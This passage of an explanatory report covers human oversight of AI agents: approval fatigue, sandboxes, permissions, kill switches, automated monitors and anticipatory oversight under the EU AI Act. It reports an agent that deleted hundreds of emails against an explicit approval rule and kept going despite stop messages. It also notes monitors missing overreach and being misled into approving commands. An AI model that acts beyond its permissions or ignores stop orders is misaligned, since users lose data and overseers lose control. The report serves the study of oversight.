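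They want developers to build in pauses for thought. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows its recommendation or, before a high-stakes step, ask what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Their more familiar advice to employers includes breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular work without AI.

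Two of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues are new. An employer could track whether overseers ask for more information as the stakes rise, because an overseer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. It could also track whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. The researchers concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that people can learn to game the measures, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

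One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but not why people would fail to adapt. The higher interruption rate among experienced users suggests that some adaptation is happening. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these are necessary, but a better log helps only if the person reading it is alert enough to use it.

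### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she approved. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

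Her real inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the volume of email filled the agent's working memory, the agent compressed the earlier contents to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent then began deleting and archiving emails in bulk. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued. She ran to the computer hosting it and shut down the processes by hand, but by then it had removed hundreds of emails from her inbox.

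According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain word "stop", and that she had phrased her orders differently. If so, she didn't know how to use the stop control, the same problem a recruiter would have if their employer had never run a stop drill.

The account rests mainly on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete the emails. The cause is even less certain. Yue's explanation was that the rule was lost, but when she asked the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it. An agent's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way.

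The approval rule that failed existed only as a sentence in a conversation. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, the agent could have forgotten the rule without doing any harm. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so even a perfect stop button would probably have been too late.

### Limits set before the agent starts

Technical limits work whether or not the agent retains its instructions. Many coding agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can work freely but need permission to reach anything outside. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, sets where the agent can write, whether it can use the network and which files remain protected. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox reduced permission requests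 by 84%. With that reduction, Keller would get 32 requests a day instead of 200, and checking each for a minute would take her about half an hour.

A sandbox protects only what someone has correctly placed outside it. It also suits coding better than recruitment, because a programmer can inspect the code before releasing it, whereas much of the recruitment agent's work is emailing people outside the company.

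Permissions set in advance can also be too broad. Keller let the agent email applicants so that it could ask about missing documents, but the same rule would let it send 900 rejections. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research that found this problem of permissions not fitting a later context. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task called for. For example, if Keller asks the agent to tidy up duplicate records, it could merge the records of two applicants with the same name without breaking any access rule.

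Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would reduce the load further. In a simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that reducing the number of requests helps only if the important ones remain, and that approval protects only against the effects the request describes. A request to "send email to applicant 512" is not enough if Keller cannot see that the email is a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests also show whether the user can undo the action. The employer's two-day hold on letters keeps a rejection reversible until the letter goes out. But approval at the last step won't protect the driver with the foreign licence unless Keller can see how the agent reached that step.

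Spending limits and step caps help stop an agent stuck in a loop. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested both, along with pauses that end only when a person approves. He recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that the agent stops if the control breaks. However, a spending limit won't stop harm that costs little to cause. Sending 300 wrong rejections costs almost nothing, so the employer would do better to cap the number of rejections the agent can send before a person looks at them.

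That cap would create a checkpoint, where the agent finishes a unit of work and waits. Keller might see 30 proposed rejections together, with the evidence for each, and notice that six of the drivers have foreign licences. People seem to engage more with larger units of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts. Many of these objections may concern taste rather than danger. The agent also may not follow its plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

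### Automated monitors that alert a person

AI companies increasingly have a second AI system, or monitor, answer an agent's permission requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by its agent Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but the monitor approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

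Anthropic's monitor did much better than people in the test with planted commands, blocking 89% of them. Of the planted commands it allowed, the testers caught six and approved the other 110. Requiring the same testers to approve every action as well would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The monitor's record on real cases is weaker. In its earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 actions that went beyond what the agent's user wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history.

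Anthropic says that switching to the monitor is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled OpenAI's monitor into approving some commands it should have stopped.

These monitors check for actions such as deleting data or leaking secrets. They would not flag a polite email that rejects a qualified driver. An employer would need a monitor that checks actions against its hiring criteria, and the employer would then have to measure how many errors that monitor misses. Keller cannot measure this if she sees only the three actions in 10,000 that reach her, so she should also read a random sample of the actions that the monitor approved.

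### Anticipatory oversight

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the fullest philosophical account of anticipatory oversight, which means setting the rules before a system runs. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns often reveals harm only after it has happened.

The paper's example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, taking dozens of these actions an hour. Before the agent starts, the head gives it a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for referring a matter to her. After the agent has worked within that agenda, she inspects the logs and the reasons it recorded, and revises the agenda for the next round.

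The agenda for the recruitment agent might include rules that a failed register search is never a ground for rejection, that applicants get two reminders before a deadline expires, and that Keller decides every case involving a foreign licence. Each week she would read a sample of cases and add any missing rules.

Managers have long delegated work to people in much the same way, but Baum and colleagues point out that an employee absorbs an organisation's unwritten commitments through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. With an agent, the employer has to make those commitments explicit. The approach's main weakness is that employers can overlook some of them, as when nobody thought of foreign licences until the agent had turned some drivers away.

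Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying the agenda, translating it for the agent, complying with it and inspecting the results. Yue had specified clearly enough what she wanted, so the failure in her case came at a later stage. Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even when they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. In the recruitment example, this would make the managers who set the rules responsible, unless they simply have Keller sign the agenda. The account is philosophical, and whether people who oversee agents this way prevent more harm has yet to be tested.

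### Whether agents can meet Article 14

Many agents don't have to meet the AI Act's oversight requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that tidies a private inbox would normally fall outside Article 14, even if it deletes a lot of email. Article 14 would cover the recruitment agent, as it does the screening software.

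Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people. More generally, they argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is distinct. All three assumptions are harder to maintain for an agent that chooses its own tools and steps.

Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is arguably compatible with Article 14. The disagreement is partly about what it means to oversee a system while it is in use. If that means following the agent's actions as they happen, no recruiter can do it for 9,600 actions a week. Baum and colleagues count the instructions beforehand and the inspection afterwards as part of each round of an agent's work, so in their view a person who gives the instructions and inspects the results is overseeing a system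 in use.

Their reading is plausible, because Article 14 requires measures that match a system's risks and autonomy but doesn't require a person to approve each action. But an agenda alone would not be enough, because the overseer's ability to override and stop the agent depends on how the provider built it. A recruitment agent that holds its letters for two days, records why it rejected each applicant and stops when Keller presses a button has a good chance of complying. It would be much harder to argue that an agent complies if it sends each rejection immediately and takes stop orders through a chat window.
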